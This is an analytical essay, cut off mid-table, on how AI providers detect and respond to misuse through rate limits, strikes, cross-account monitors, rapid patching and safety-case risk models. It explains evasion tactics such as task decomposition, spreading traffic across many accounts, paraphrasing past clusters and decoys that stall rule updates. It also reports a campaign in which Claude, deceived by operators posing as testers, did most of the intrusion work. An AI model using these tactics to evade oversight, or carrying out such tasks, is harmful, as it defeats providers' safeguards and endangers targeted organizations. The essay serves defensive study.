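SESG's rule for releasing a new version can allow the same mistake. On a test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, a classifier that catches 98 of the attacks can flag eight of the harmless requests and still have an F1 score of 95%. On an earlier threat, where the rule allows a loss of five percentage points, a classifier that previously flagged no harmless requests could flag ten and still be released. A separate limit on false positives for each kind of use would be stricter, but the provider would need confirmed harmless examples of each kind, including kinds attackers have only just started to imitate.

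## Limits and monitoring across accounts

Retraining improves how a classifier judges a single request, but a harmful project can consist of requests that are each acceptable on their own. To catch such a project, a safeguard has to keep some record of earlier requests. Researchers call these safeguards stateful, and the simplest ones store a single number for each account.

### What a rate limit can stop

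A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send. Engineers often build it as a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to $b$ tokens and refills at $r$ tokens an hour, and every request uses one up. (These tokens are only counters, unrelated to the pieces of text that language models process.) When the bucket is empty, the system rejects requests until a new token arrives. In any period of $T$ hours, an account can therefore send at most

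$$b + rT$$

requests, which is a full bucket plus whatever flows in during that time. The capacity $b$ matters most for a short burst and the refill rate $r$ for long-term use.

Suppose $b = 50$ and $r = 10$, and a script tries 5,000 jailbreaks from one account in six hours. The limit lets only 110 reach the model. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the limit reduces the chance of at least one success from above 99% to about 10%. But over thirty days the same account can send 7,250 requests, which brings the chance back above 99%. The limit has delayed the attacker by weeks, which is useful if another safeguard detects the account in the meantime.

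A rate limit does nothing to stop slow misuse. A person who needs forty answers over two months sends less than one request a day, and a limit low enough to stop that would also stop almost everyone else.

Spreading the burst across several accounts also defeats the limit, because $k$ accounts can send $k(b + rT)$ requests. With 46 accounts, all 5,000 attempts get through in six hours, and each account sends only about 109.

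A provider could deduct ten tokens instead of one for each request with a high classifier score, which would limit the single account to 11 attempts in six hours instead of 110. But the attacker could make up the difference with more accounts, and the chemistry students would also run out of tokens ten times as fast whenever their questions scored high.

### Strikes and how long to keep them

A strike system counts suspected or confirmed violations instead of requests. After enough strikes, the provider suspends the account for a while or bans it. The difficult choice is how long a strike should count.

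Suppose a provider suspends any account that gets three flags within a fixed window, and the classifier flags each harmless request independently with probability 0.1%. The table shows the chance that a harmless user gets three or more flags in a given window, and what happens to an attacker whose requests draw one flag a week.

| | 7-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Light user, 10 requests a day | 0.005% | 6% |
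| Heavy user, 1,000 requests a day | 97% | almost certain |
| Attacker, one flag a week | never suspended | suspended in week three |

If the service's million harmless requests a day came from 100,000 light users, about five of them would be over the limit at any time with the seven-day window, and about 6,300 with the 90-day window. For light users, an easy improvement is to require more flags in the 90-day window. With a limit of eight flags, fewer than one light user in 100,000 would be over it at any time, and the attacker would still reach it after seven weeks. A provider can run this rule alongside the seven-day one.

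A developer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day collects about 90 flags in 90 days, so a provider that applies a fixed limit low enough to be useful for other accounts will suspend them. The provider could instead judge each account's flags against its volume and, for example, act on this one only above 118 flags, which is three standard deviations more than expected. But then someone using a busy account like this could add about 28 flagged requests in three months without exceeding the limit. If flags lead only to review and do not block the answer, that person would get about 28 answers, which is close to Anthropic's estimate of how many a biological weapon would take. An attacker could also send extra harmless requests to raise the limit.

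Real flags aren't independent either. A toxicologist may trigger the same false alarm every working day, and if strikes stay on record for a long time, that one classifier mistake leads to a ban. Having staff confirm violations before they count as strikes helps prevent this. When a provider corrects a classifier, it should presumably also delete the strikes that the old version's mistakes caused.

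### Accounts are not people

Someone whose account is banned can open another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Each ban still delays an attacker, and a risk estimate can include that delay. OpenAI tried to prevent such returns when it acted against a scam operation in Cambodia in August 2026. It blocked new registrations as well as banning accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

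One account can also serve many people. Anthropic found a reseller's account that passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One customer drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A strike count for the account would have mixed that customer's requests with everyone else's.

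Thieves can take over a legitimate customer's account, too. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, an article on Google's threat report of November 2026, describes criminals who broke into companies' cloud systems and used up their model quotas. In some cases, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Such a burst comes from an account with a clean record and generous limits, and banning it would harm the victim. Comparing the account's current use with its past use would probably reveal the burst sooner than a fixed limit would.

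### When each request is only a piece

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured what an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task into questions that look innocent. Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model breaks up the task, the strong one answers the pieces, and the weak one puts the answers together. They define the gain, or misuse uplift, as

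$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of the tasks $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ the share that the weak model completes alone.

Measuring this required questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. Out of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed the filters. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, 18.7% under the best of the ordinary jailbreaks, and 50.6% when the questions were split. The questions were multiple choice and refusals counted as wrong, so random guessing would have scored higher than 1.3%. Splitting had no such advantage with models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reached 88.7% under jailbreaks and 82.0% with split questions.

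Detectors that check one input at a time were much worse at catching the split questions than at catching jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues therefore propose keeping a buffer of each user's past questions and answers and judging them together. They call the approach promising, but it depends on the provider being able to track each user through a stable account or identifier.

### A monitor that groups requests by content

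*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by a team with some of the same members, examines attacks whose pieces come from different accounts. The team first built a test attack in which a supervising model hands out small tasks that look like ordinary engineering. On ten hard security exercises, an open model solved none alone but 37% when it directed stronger GPT-5.2 agents in this way, none of which was given the full task.

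Their monitor begins like any other. For each new request $x_t$, together with the conversation so far, a language model gives a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The system then converts the same text into a list of numbers $e_t$ that reflects its meaning, as Sangfor's system does, and looks for the closest existing cluster:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \,\langle e_t, c_j\rangle$$

Here $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and the angle brackets denote similarity. If the highest similarity is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. The method ignores which account sent the request.

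Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and sorted by score. The system adds up the $k$ highest scores:

$$E_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}$$

A new request goes to a second check if $E_j$ passes a threshold and at least $k$ earlier conversations score above a minimum. A request also goes there if it looks suspicious by itself but not bad enough to refuse outright. In the second check, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in its cluster and decides whether to allow the request. The model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

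Suppose a monitor refuses single requests that score above 0.8, and five accounts each send one that scores 0.4. All five would normally pass. With $k = 5$, their scores total 2.0, so a threshold of 1.8 would trigger a review. Adding every score in the cluster would also trigger reviews of harmless traffic, because 10,000 harmless requests at 0.01 each would total 100.

The clusters also make the monitor fast enough for live traffic. If 100,000 past conversations fall into 1,000 clusters, the monitor compares each new request with 1,000 clusters instead of 100,000 conversations. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor. The slow second check mostly affected the remaining 1%, or about 10,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million.

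### What the monitor gained

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 attack tasks into harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats, with fresh harmless samples in each of five rounds. There were either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The ordinary monitor in the table used the same language model but read one conversation at a time.

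| Harmless per harmful conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the time to detection fell about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Missed campaigns were counted at their full length, so part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching each one sooner.

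Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The recall figures in the table don't clearly show this, since the gap is around ten percentage points in both mixes, though at different false positive rates. A narrowing would still make sense. If one harmless conversation in a thousand scores above 0.4, a cluster of 1,000 contains about one such score, while a cluster of 100,000 contains about 100. Those could fill the top five places and displace the evidence of an attack.

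This matters because misuse is usually even rarer in real traffic. The mix of 100 harmless conversations to 1 harmful one matches the burst in the running example, but the ratio on an ordinary day is 10,000 to 1. The false positive rates are also high for a public service. A provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them at a rate of 1.47%.

Harmless drift could also cause false alarms, because the chemistry students' questions would form a cluster with many middling scores. Only the second check could distinguish the students from a misuse campaign.

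Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They knew exactly how it worked and could see its scores and clusters. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread one campaign across neighbouring clusters and delay its review, so the final version compares each request with several related clusters. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false positives, much as old strikes do for an individual account.

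The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers tend to reuse variants of what nearly worked, even when they change accounts, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as this related evidence built up across sessions. A longer history within one conversation soon stopped helping. The monitor should therefore help against bursts in which many people paste versions of the same jailbreak. The evidence for slow campaigns is weaker, because the researchers inserted the attacks at random points in a stream of conversations and measured time in steps. The results don't show whether the monitor would still have the first pieces of a campaign that lasts two months.

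### An espionage campaign that ran at machine speed

Real campaigns give some idea of how long detection and response take, though providers publish few dates. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attempts on about 30 organizations, a handful of which succeeded. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Their software broke each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

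The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the following ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It does not give the number of accounts or the date the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. The individual steps of the operation were much faster than the investigation. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database.

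At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. At two requests a second, one account would empty the example bucket of 50 tokens in under half a minute. But harmless coding agents also work faster than any person can type, so a provider that serves them must set its limits far higher.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, although it says industry partners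 corroborated some of them.

Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each over the whole campaign. Users typically asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as many honest customers do. The campaign stood out because tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and synchronized timing.

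Anthropic doesn't give start dates or response times for these campaigns, but says it detected the largest, with over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. A safeguard that took a week to adapt would have been several days behind them.

The September 2026 report covers later campaigns and gives more detail on volume. The last column of the table assumes the operators spread the traffic evenly across their accounts.

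| Company, according to Anthropic | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The example bucket allows 240 requests a day in the long run. It would have slowed the first two campaigns but hardly affected the others. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba came to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and act against them together instead of one by one. This should make it harder for operators to move to spare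 accounts, but some accounts presumably stay open longer while investigators look for the rest.

Other campaigns are much slower. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that nearly 100 such articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, which is fewer than two a week. A request to improve an article about foreign policy also contains almost nothing that a classifier would flag.

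Evidence from outside a provider's own traffic can help with monitoring across accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes several accounts that the company connected to one Russian-speaking malware developer. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups after seeing posts about their activities in a Telegram channel.

### The privacy objection

To link accounts, a provider has to compare the payment details, network addresses and conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. Some will look connected by accident. Students on one campus share a network, and a journalist may have good reasons to keep two accounts apart. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built also stores excerpts from suspicious conversations and shows them to a model judging somebody else's request. A user can therefore get a refusal partly because of what strangers typed, and has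 no practical way to contest it.

When a provider's staff investigate traffic, they may come across sensitive information. While looking into the copying campaigns, Anthropic found conversations from people who thought they were using a different company's model. The conversations included names, email addresses, internal company documents and working passwords. Anthropic blames the companies that forwarded them without telling their users.

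Anthropic argues that some misuse can't be recognized without monitoring across accounts. In biology, the same question can serve a vaccine or a weapon, so a classifier can't reliably judge intent. Anthropic concludes that granting access to such material requires information about accounts and institutions, and at least some retained data. The covert platform for virologists supports this argument, since it hid its content by using a service whose provider keeps no record of conversations. However, Anthropic's classifier had blocked the request that started that investigation and every exchange associated with it, so the company needed to look across accounts only to find out who was behind the request.

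Successful cases can't show how many harmless conversations investigators read to find them. Anthropic reduces this exposure by using summaries for some kinds of misuse. Deleting records sooner would protect users further, but it would leave investigators with less history for detecting slow misuse. If a provider kept conversations for only 30 days, its investigators would see about seven of the Iranian operation's hundred articles at a time.

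## Response time: what a campaign achieves before the safeguard changes

Noticing a campaign doesn't stop it. The provider still has to change something, and until then attackers can carry on. The number of harmful answers they get is

$$S = v\,p\,\min(C,\; D + R)$$

Here $v$ is the number of attempts per hour, $p$ is the share that passes, and $C$ is the length of the campaign in hours. $D$ is the time to detection, from the start of the campaign to the first alarm, and $R$ is the response time, from the alarm to a change that stops the attack.

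Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts an hour, 5% succeed, and the provider takes 6 hours to detect the campaign and another 20 to patch the safeguard. Twenty hours is realistic, since a round of retraining at Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours, as described earlier. If the campaign continues until the patch arrives, 26 hours after it began, the attackers get 1,300 harmful answers. If it lasts only 10 hours, they get 500, and the patch prevents none of them because it arrives 16 hours after the last attempt.

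The table shows what various improvements would achieve.

| | 10-hour campaign | Campaign of several days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours to detect, 20 to patch, 5% pass | 500 | 1,300 |
| Patch in 10 hours | 500 | 800 |
| Detect in 1 hour | 500 | 1,050 |
| Detect in 1 hour, patch in 10 | 500 | 550 |
| Detect in 1 hour, patch in 5 | 300 | 300 |
| Original delays, 2.5% pass | 250 | 650 |

Responding faster does not reduce what the short campaign achieves until the two delays total less than ten hours. Cutting the total delay from 26 hours to 11, for example, would make no difference. A lower pass rate helps immediately because that protection is already in place when the campaign begins.

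A larger burst usually sets off the alarm sooner, but in a large burst the response time matters far more than the time to detection. Suppose the alarm goes off after 6,000 attempts, however long they take to arrive. That takes 6 hours at 1,000 attempts an hour and 36 minutes at 10,000 an hour. But at the higher rate, ten times as many attempts get through during the 20 hours of patching. The campaign gets 10,300 harmful answers instead of 1,300, nearly all of them after the alarm.

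### Patching from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole family after seeing only a few examples, instead of looking for a safeguard that no jailbreak could beat. They pointed out that people had broken even strong defences within hours of release.

To measure how well this works, they built a benchmark from six known attack strategies. One hides a request in a cipher, another steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns, and a third fills a long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. They also prepared an altered version of each strategy to imitate an attacker who adapts. For instance, they might give the defence a request in Caesar cipher and later test it on one in Morse code. The training attacks, the test attacks and the altered attacks each used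 a separate set of 100 harmful tasks.

All the defences they compared start with jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, describes the trick and writes similar prompts for other harmful tasks, up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues then tried five ways of using these prompts:

- fine-tuning the safeguard classifier that reads requests, in this case Llama Guard 2;
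- showing that classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a request;
- training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts;
- having a language model write text-matching rules;
- adding a reminder to the user's prompt that makes the main model less likely to comply.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three main models, and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. The text-matching rules also cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse on altered ones, as one would expect of rules that match particular wording.

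Much of the fine-tuned classifier's improvement came from the generated examples. Without them, it still let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on all of them. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, though less consistently. Sometimes the model failed to write a usable example. When asked for an enciphered request about breaking into a network, it produced a string of numbers that decoded to a vague question about building a device that needs no password.

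All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, and fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They caution that the classifier had probably not been trained on WildChat before, the source of their harmless requests, so some of the benefit may come from adapting to that dataset.

The benchmark measures response time in examples rather than hours. Fine-tuning made one pass over about 12,000 prompts and changed only a small part of the classifier, so it presumably takes hours rather than days. A provider would also have to find the first example, test the new classifier and release it. The experiment assumes that someone can recognize a harmful answer after it has gone out, and that this example then reaches the defence.

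Peng and colleagues name conditions under which a provider can rely on rapid response. The provider must learn of jailbreaks, perhaps through bounties, before malicious users exploit them, and must be able to update its system quickly. The method must also work on new kinds of attack. Finally, they consider rapid response alone inadequate if a single answer can do serious damage. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or first tries the jailbreak on something trivial and so reveals it to the provider.

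### What still gets through

A patch rarely lowers the pass rate to zero. If it falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the campaign's total becomes

$$S = v\,\bigl[\,p_0\,W + p_1\,(C - W)\,\bigr], \qquad W = \min(C,\; D+R)$$

A 30-day campaign with 1,000 attempts an hour gets 1,300 harmful answers before the patch. If the patch then cuts the pass rate by a factor of 15, as on the altered attacks, the campaign gets about 2,300 more in the remaining time. A factor of 240 reduces that to about 145. Cutting the patching time from 20 hours to 5 would prevent about 700 harmful answers, while raising the factor from 15 to 240 would prevent about 2,170. A provider may therefore do better to spend a few more hours on a patch that also covers variations if the campaign is long, but it should release the quick patch if the campaign lasts only a day or two.

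Evidence from a game suggests that ordinary patches are much weaker than either factor. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses the game, in which players protect a model with written instructions and try to break other players' protection with prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. After a breach, most defenders who made a change rewrote their instructions. Attacks from the family that had got through succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% after it. Against other defenders, the same families succeeded 25% and 26% of the time over the same periods, so the attacks had not become weaker. Where defenders changed nothing after a breach, the success rate stayed at 55%.

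Players were not randomly assigned to change their defences, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even if the change caused the whole reduction in the success rate, a factor of about 2.4, more than a fifth of the attacks still got through. A campaign that carried on with the same technique would have kept much of its value.

How much a patch covers also determines how long the whole job takes. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works this out for a system with $N$ attacks that initially succeed, where each round uncovers one of the $N$ at random. If every repair stops only the attack that someone found, the expected number of rounds until all are fixed is

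$$N\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

For 1,000 attacks, that is about 7,500 rounds, many of which turn up something already fixed. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the same formula with 10 in place of 1,000 gives about 29 rounds. Jailbreak proliferation is meant to provide this advantage. But a family that rarely turns up can still stay open for a long time. If it accounts for one in a thousand discoveries, finding the first example takes a thousand discoveries on average, no matter how good the repair is.

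### Letting agents write the defence

The quickest way to respond is to skip retraining. In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), one agent compares each request with a library of known jailbreaks, and another checks the main model's answer. When the second agent catches something the first missed, the system adds the request to the library. The library started empty, and the first agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. A campaign making 1,000 attempts an hour would send that many in less than six minutes.

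Detection varied widely around this average, depending on the attack. It reached almost 100% after a few examples when attackers reused a fixed template, but stayed much lower for two automated methods that repeatedly reword the prompt, because the new versions looked less like the stored ones. The library is therefore best suited to a burst in which thousands of people paste the same text. It also relies on the second agent to catch attacks that the first misses. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the second agent caught only about 16% of those the first had missed, so five out of six would never have entered the library. The checks are also slow, taking about seven seconds before the main model starts and nearly four more after it finishes.

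*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects AI agents from instructions hidden in web pages, files and search results, and uses agents to write new detection rules. Someone other than the user usually wrote the hidden text, so this isn't misuse in the sense used so far, but the provider still has to update its safeguards before an attack campaign achieves much.

CAITLYN starts with a library of 24 defences. Fast scripts check each incoming text first, and a language model examines whatever they let through. When an attack gets past both, a separate agent tries to write a rule that would have caught it. It can propose up to three rules per round for up to five rounds. To pass, a rule must match every example of the new attack and flag no more than one of five harmless texts. A second agent reviews the proposals, and the system keeps a record of earlier failures. A final filter removes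 rules that match too much ordinary text.

Liang and colleagues wrote 200 attacks in nine families for the main test. In one family, a file gives a company's real security contact and then, in a later field, the attacker's address. Without new rules, between 72.5% and 80% of the attacks succeeded against three agents, whichever defence was in use. The new rules reduced this to about 39%.

That figure is an average across attack families, and the new rules stopped almost every attack in some families but few in others. Attacks from two families never succeeded against any defence. In three others, the new rules cut the success rate from nearly 100% to between 0% and 4%, while in the remaining four it stayed between 83% and 100%. All four surviving rules look for a single pattern, a line of text that feeds a command straight to the computer, so they don't stop attacks that lack it. The result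 also looks better than it would on new attacks, because 100 of the 200 attacks were ones the system had learned from.

In a separate test, the system received the nine families one after another and then had to detect 100 attacks it hadn't learned from. Detection rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives. When the system received the missed attacks from all nine families together, it wrote no usable rules, because no rule could match such a varied set. This suggests that the system may struggle with bursts that combine several new techniques, unless something sorts the attacks first.

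Only 18 of the agents' 77 runs in the main experiment ended with an accepted rule, and only four rules survived the final filter. Liang and colleagues report this effort in rounds and in text generated, about 2.2 million tokens, but not in hours. Under their default settings, the system waits 60 minutes between runs and allows ten a day, so 77 runs would take roughly eight days. If the system has only detected odd behaviour and has no example of the attack, a new rule must first complete 50 trial scans without blocking anything.

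Those limits keep an attacker from running up the provider's bill by triggering repeated runs. But they also let the attacker delay the response. Ten harmless decoys, sent an hour apart, would use up the day's runs in nine hours, and the real attack could follow before the next day's allowance begins.

Liang and colleagues also let an attacker read the four rules and rewrite attacks that the rules had blocked, with up to five tries each. Of 113 blocked attacks, 50 contained a fixed target that identified them as attacks. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through. One more update caught all 38, but it raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that means 16,000 more false flags daily. An attacker could presumably rewrite the 38 attacks again to get past the update.

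Blocking the first version of a jailbreak is weak evidence that the campaign is over. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs, and the attacking agent could read each repair. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of those rounds, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker found a way around it. People who attack a chatbot can also adapt, but they usually can't read its classifier, so they have to learn from refusals, which takes longer and leaves traces.

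### A safety case that allows a month

A provider might accept all these delays if the harm it fears would take even longer to cause. Clymer and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation in their safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Their hypothetical developer wants to keep the expected harm from novices, people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, below a fixed limit. They assume that a novice's whole effort to cause large-scale harm takes at least two weeks. They call this effort an attempt, but the rest of this section calls it a project to avoid confusion with single requests.

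The developer first estimates how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Skilled testers try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets over time. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds the time it would take to open a new account. Real bans would make the testers spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer gets the time for a new account from a separate group of testers, who try to get round the identity checks. The result is $E(r)$, the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests.

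The risk model then asks how many people would still persist. Let $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ be the chance that a project succeeds after time $t$ if the assistant doesn't exist, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with safeguards. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per day, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

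Safeguards increase the time a novice needs but don't change what they can eventually achieve. Suppose someone needs 40 answers and can use two a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards 40 times adds 30 days, they finish on day 50, unless they give up first.

The expected yearly harm with safeguards is

$$R_{\text{post}} = a\,h \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

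where $a$ is the number of projects per year, $h$ the expected damage if one succeeds, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The harm without any assistant, $R_{\text{none}}$, has $p_{\text{none}}$ in place of $p_{\text{post}}$. (The paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ there, but its own definitions call for $p_{\text{none}}$.) The risk that the assistant adds is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$.

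This also explains why the hypothetical developer's patching every 24 hours would be so effective against slow projects. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice can use at most about three answers a day, so if each jailbreak lasts only a day, 40 answers require 14 different jailbreaks. The developer finds jailbreaks through its classifiers, the internet and a bounty, and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. A jailbreak that one person keeps secret and the classifiers don't detect would not be found in any of these ways and could keep working.

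To see what happens if safeguards fail completely, Clymer and colleagues then simulate many deployments in which projects begin at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless, and nobody fixes it. Every project under way continues from the point it has reached, at the speed it would have without safeguards. Risk rises quickly and eventually levels off at a higher value. In their example, it crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that always responds within a month, if necessary by restricting access, would therefore act well before risk crosses the limit.

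The reasoning is sound for a harm that takes months of work, and it is cautious to assume that the safeguards fail completely. But an actual provider should not be guided by either figure, because the three-month figure comes from example settings in what Clymer and colleagues describe as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they call the one-month figure arbitrary.

### If the jailbreak brings a surge

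The simulation also assumes that the release of the jailbreak doesn't change how many projects begin or how they are spaced, which rules out a burst. In practice, a jailbreak that anyone can copy might bring in people who would not otherwise have tried.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. It is only an illustration, with invented curves, and not a rerun of the simulation. Suppose the jailbreak adds no risk for the first 14 days, because no new project can succeed sooner. After that the added risk grows in proportion to the $k$-th power of the time since day 14, and it reaches the limit on day 90. If $m$ times as many projects begin from the day of the jailbreak onwards, the added risk is $m$ times as large on every day, and it reaches the limit on day

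$$14 + \frac{76}{m^{1/k}}$$

| New projects | Limit reached if risk grows in a straight line ($k=1$) | Limit reached if risk grows with the square of time ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | day 90 | day 90 |
| 3 times as many | day 39 | day 58 |
| 10 times as many | day 22 | day 38 |
| 30 times as many | day 17 | day 28 |

With a tenfold rise and straight-line growth, a developer that responds on day 30 is 8 days late. If risk grows slowly at first, a day-30 response is still in time, but the margin shrinks from 60 days to 8. Those 8 days may also have to cover any time the jailbreak circulates unnoticed, because under one claim in the safety case, the month starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk.

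Whether a tenfold rise is plausible depends on the harm. A new jailbreak probably won't make ten times as many people want a biological weapon, so assuming a constant number may be roughly right for that threat. That assumption is harder to defend for fraud or hacking, where people choose whatever method currently works. The illustration also leaves out projects that were already under way, which would benefit from the jailbreak but wouldn't multiply, and it has the higher number lasting permanently. If the surge in new projects lasted only a week, a response on day 30 would still interrupt many of them before they finished, although it couldn't take back the answers people had already collected.

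### Harms that take only days

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover fast harms. If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale damage within a few days, a month is too long. They doubt that a developer could update its safeguards in time, but they leave the question open. Peng and colleagues arrive at the same limit when they ask that no single failure do too much harm.

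In the OpenAI test mentioned earlier, Astra built a working attack within 12 hours. If a provider took 6 hours to detect the misuse and 20 more to patch the safeguard, an attacker with that kind of help would finish before the response was half complete. Even if the total delay were 11 hours, the provider would have just one hour to spare, and only if the attacker set off the alarm early on.

For such harms, the provider has to rely on the pass rate its safeguard had before the campaign, or on steps it can take before it understands the attack. It can lower thresholds, slow down accounts or restrict access within minutes of an alarm, then refine the response once it understands what happened. Each of these steps also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

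## Tightening safeguards during a surge, and what it costs

Who bears the cost of an emergency measure depends on which one the provider chooses.

| Emergency measure | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | People whose harmless requests resemble the attack |
| Add a second check | The provider, which pays for computing or reviewers, and users who wait for the result |
| Slow down or limit accounts | Heavy users, above all developers who run automated software |
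| Switch off a feature | Everyone who uses the feature |
| Restrict a feature to verified users | People who can't or won't prove who they are |
| Withdraw the model | All its customers, and the provider through lost sales |

A provider that knows roughly where the attack is can limit the tighter safeguards to that area. For example, it might lower the threshold only for chemistry questions from accounts less than a week old. This spares most users, but at the start of term nearly all the legitimate users affected would be new chemistry students.

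### The price of a lower threshold

Suppose the example service, which gets a million harmless requests a day, lowers its threshold and its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The safeguard then blocks 5,000 harmless requests a day instead of 1,000. Those 4,000 extra blocks happen whether or not anyone is attacking. The benefit depends on how many attacks score between the old threshold and the new one.

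In the table, the lower threshold raises detection of known attacks from 95% to 98%, and detection of a new technique from 20% to 35%. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| | Attacks that day | Missed before | Missed after | Extra harmless blocks per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
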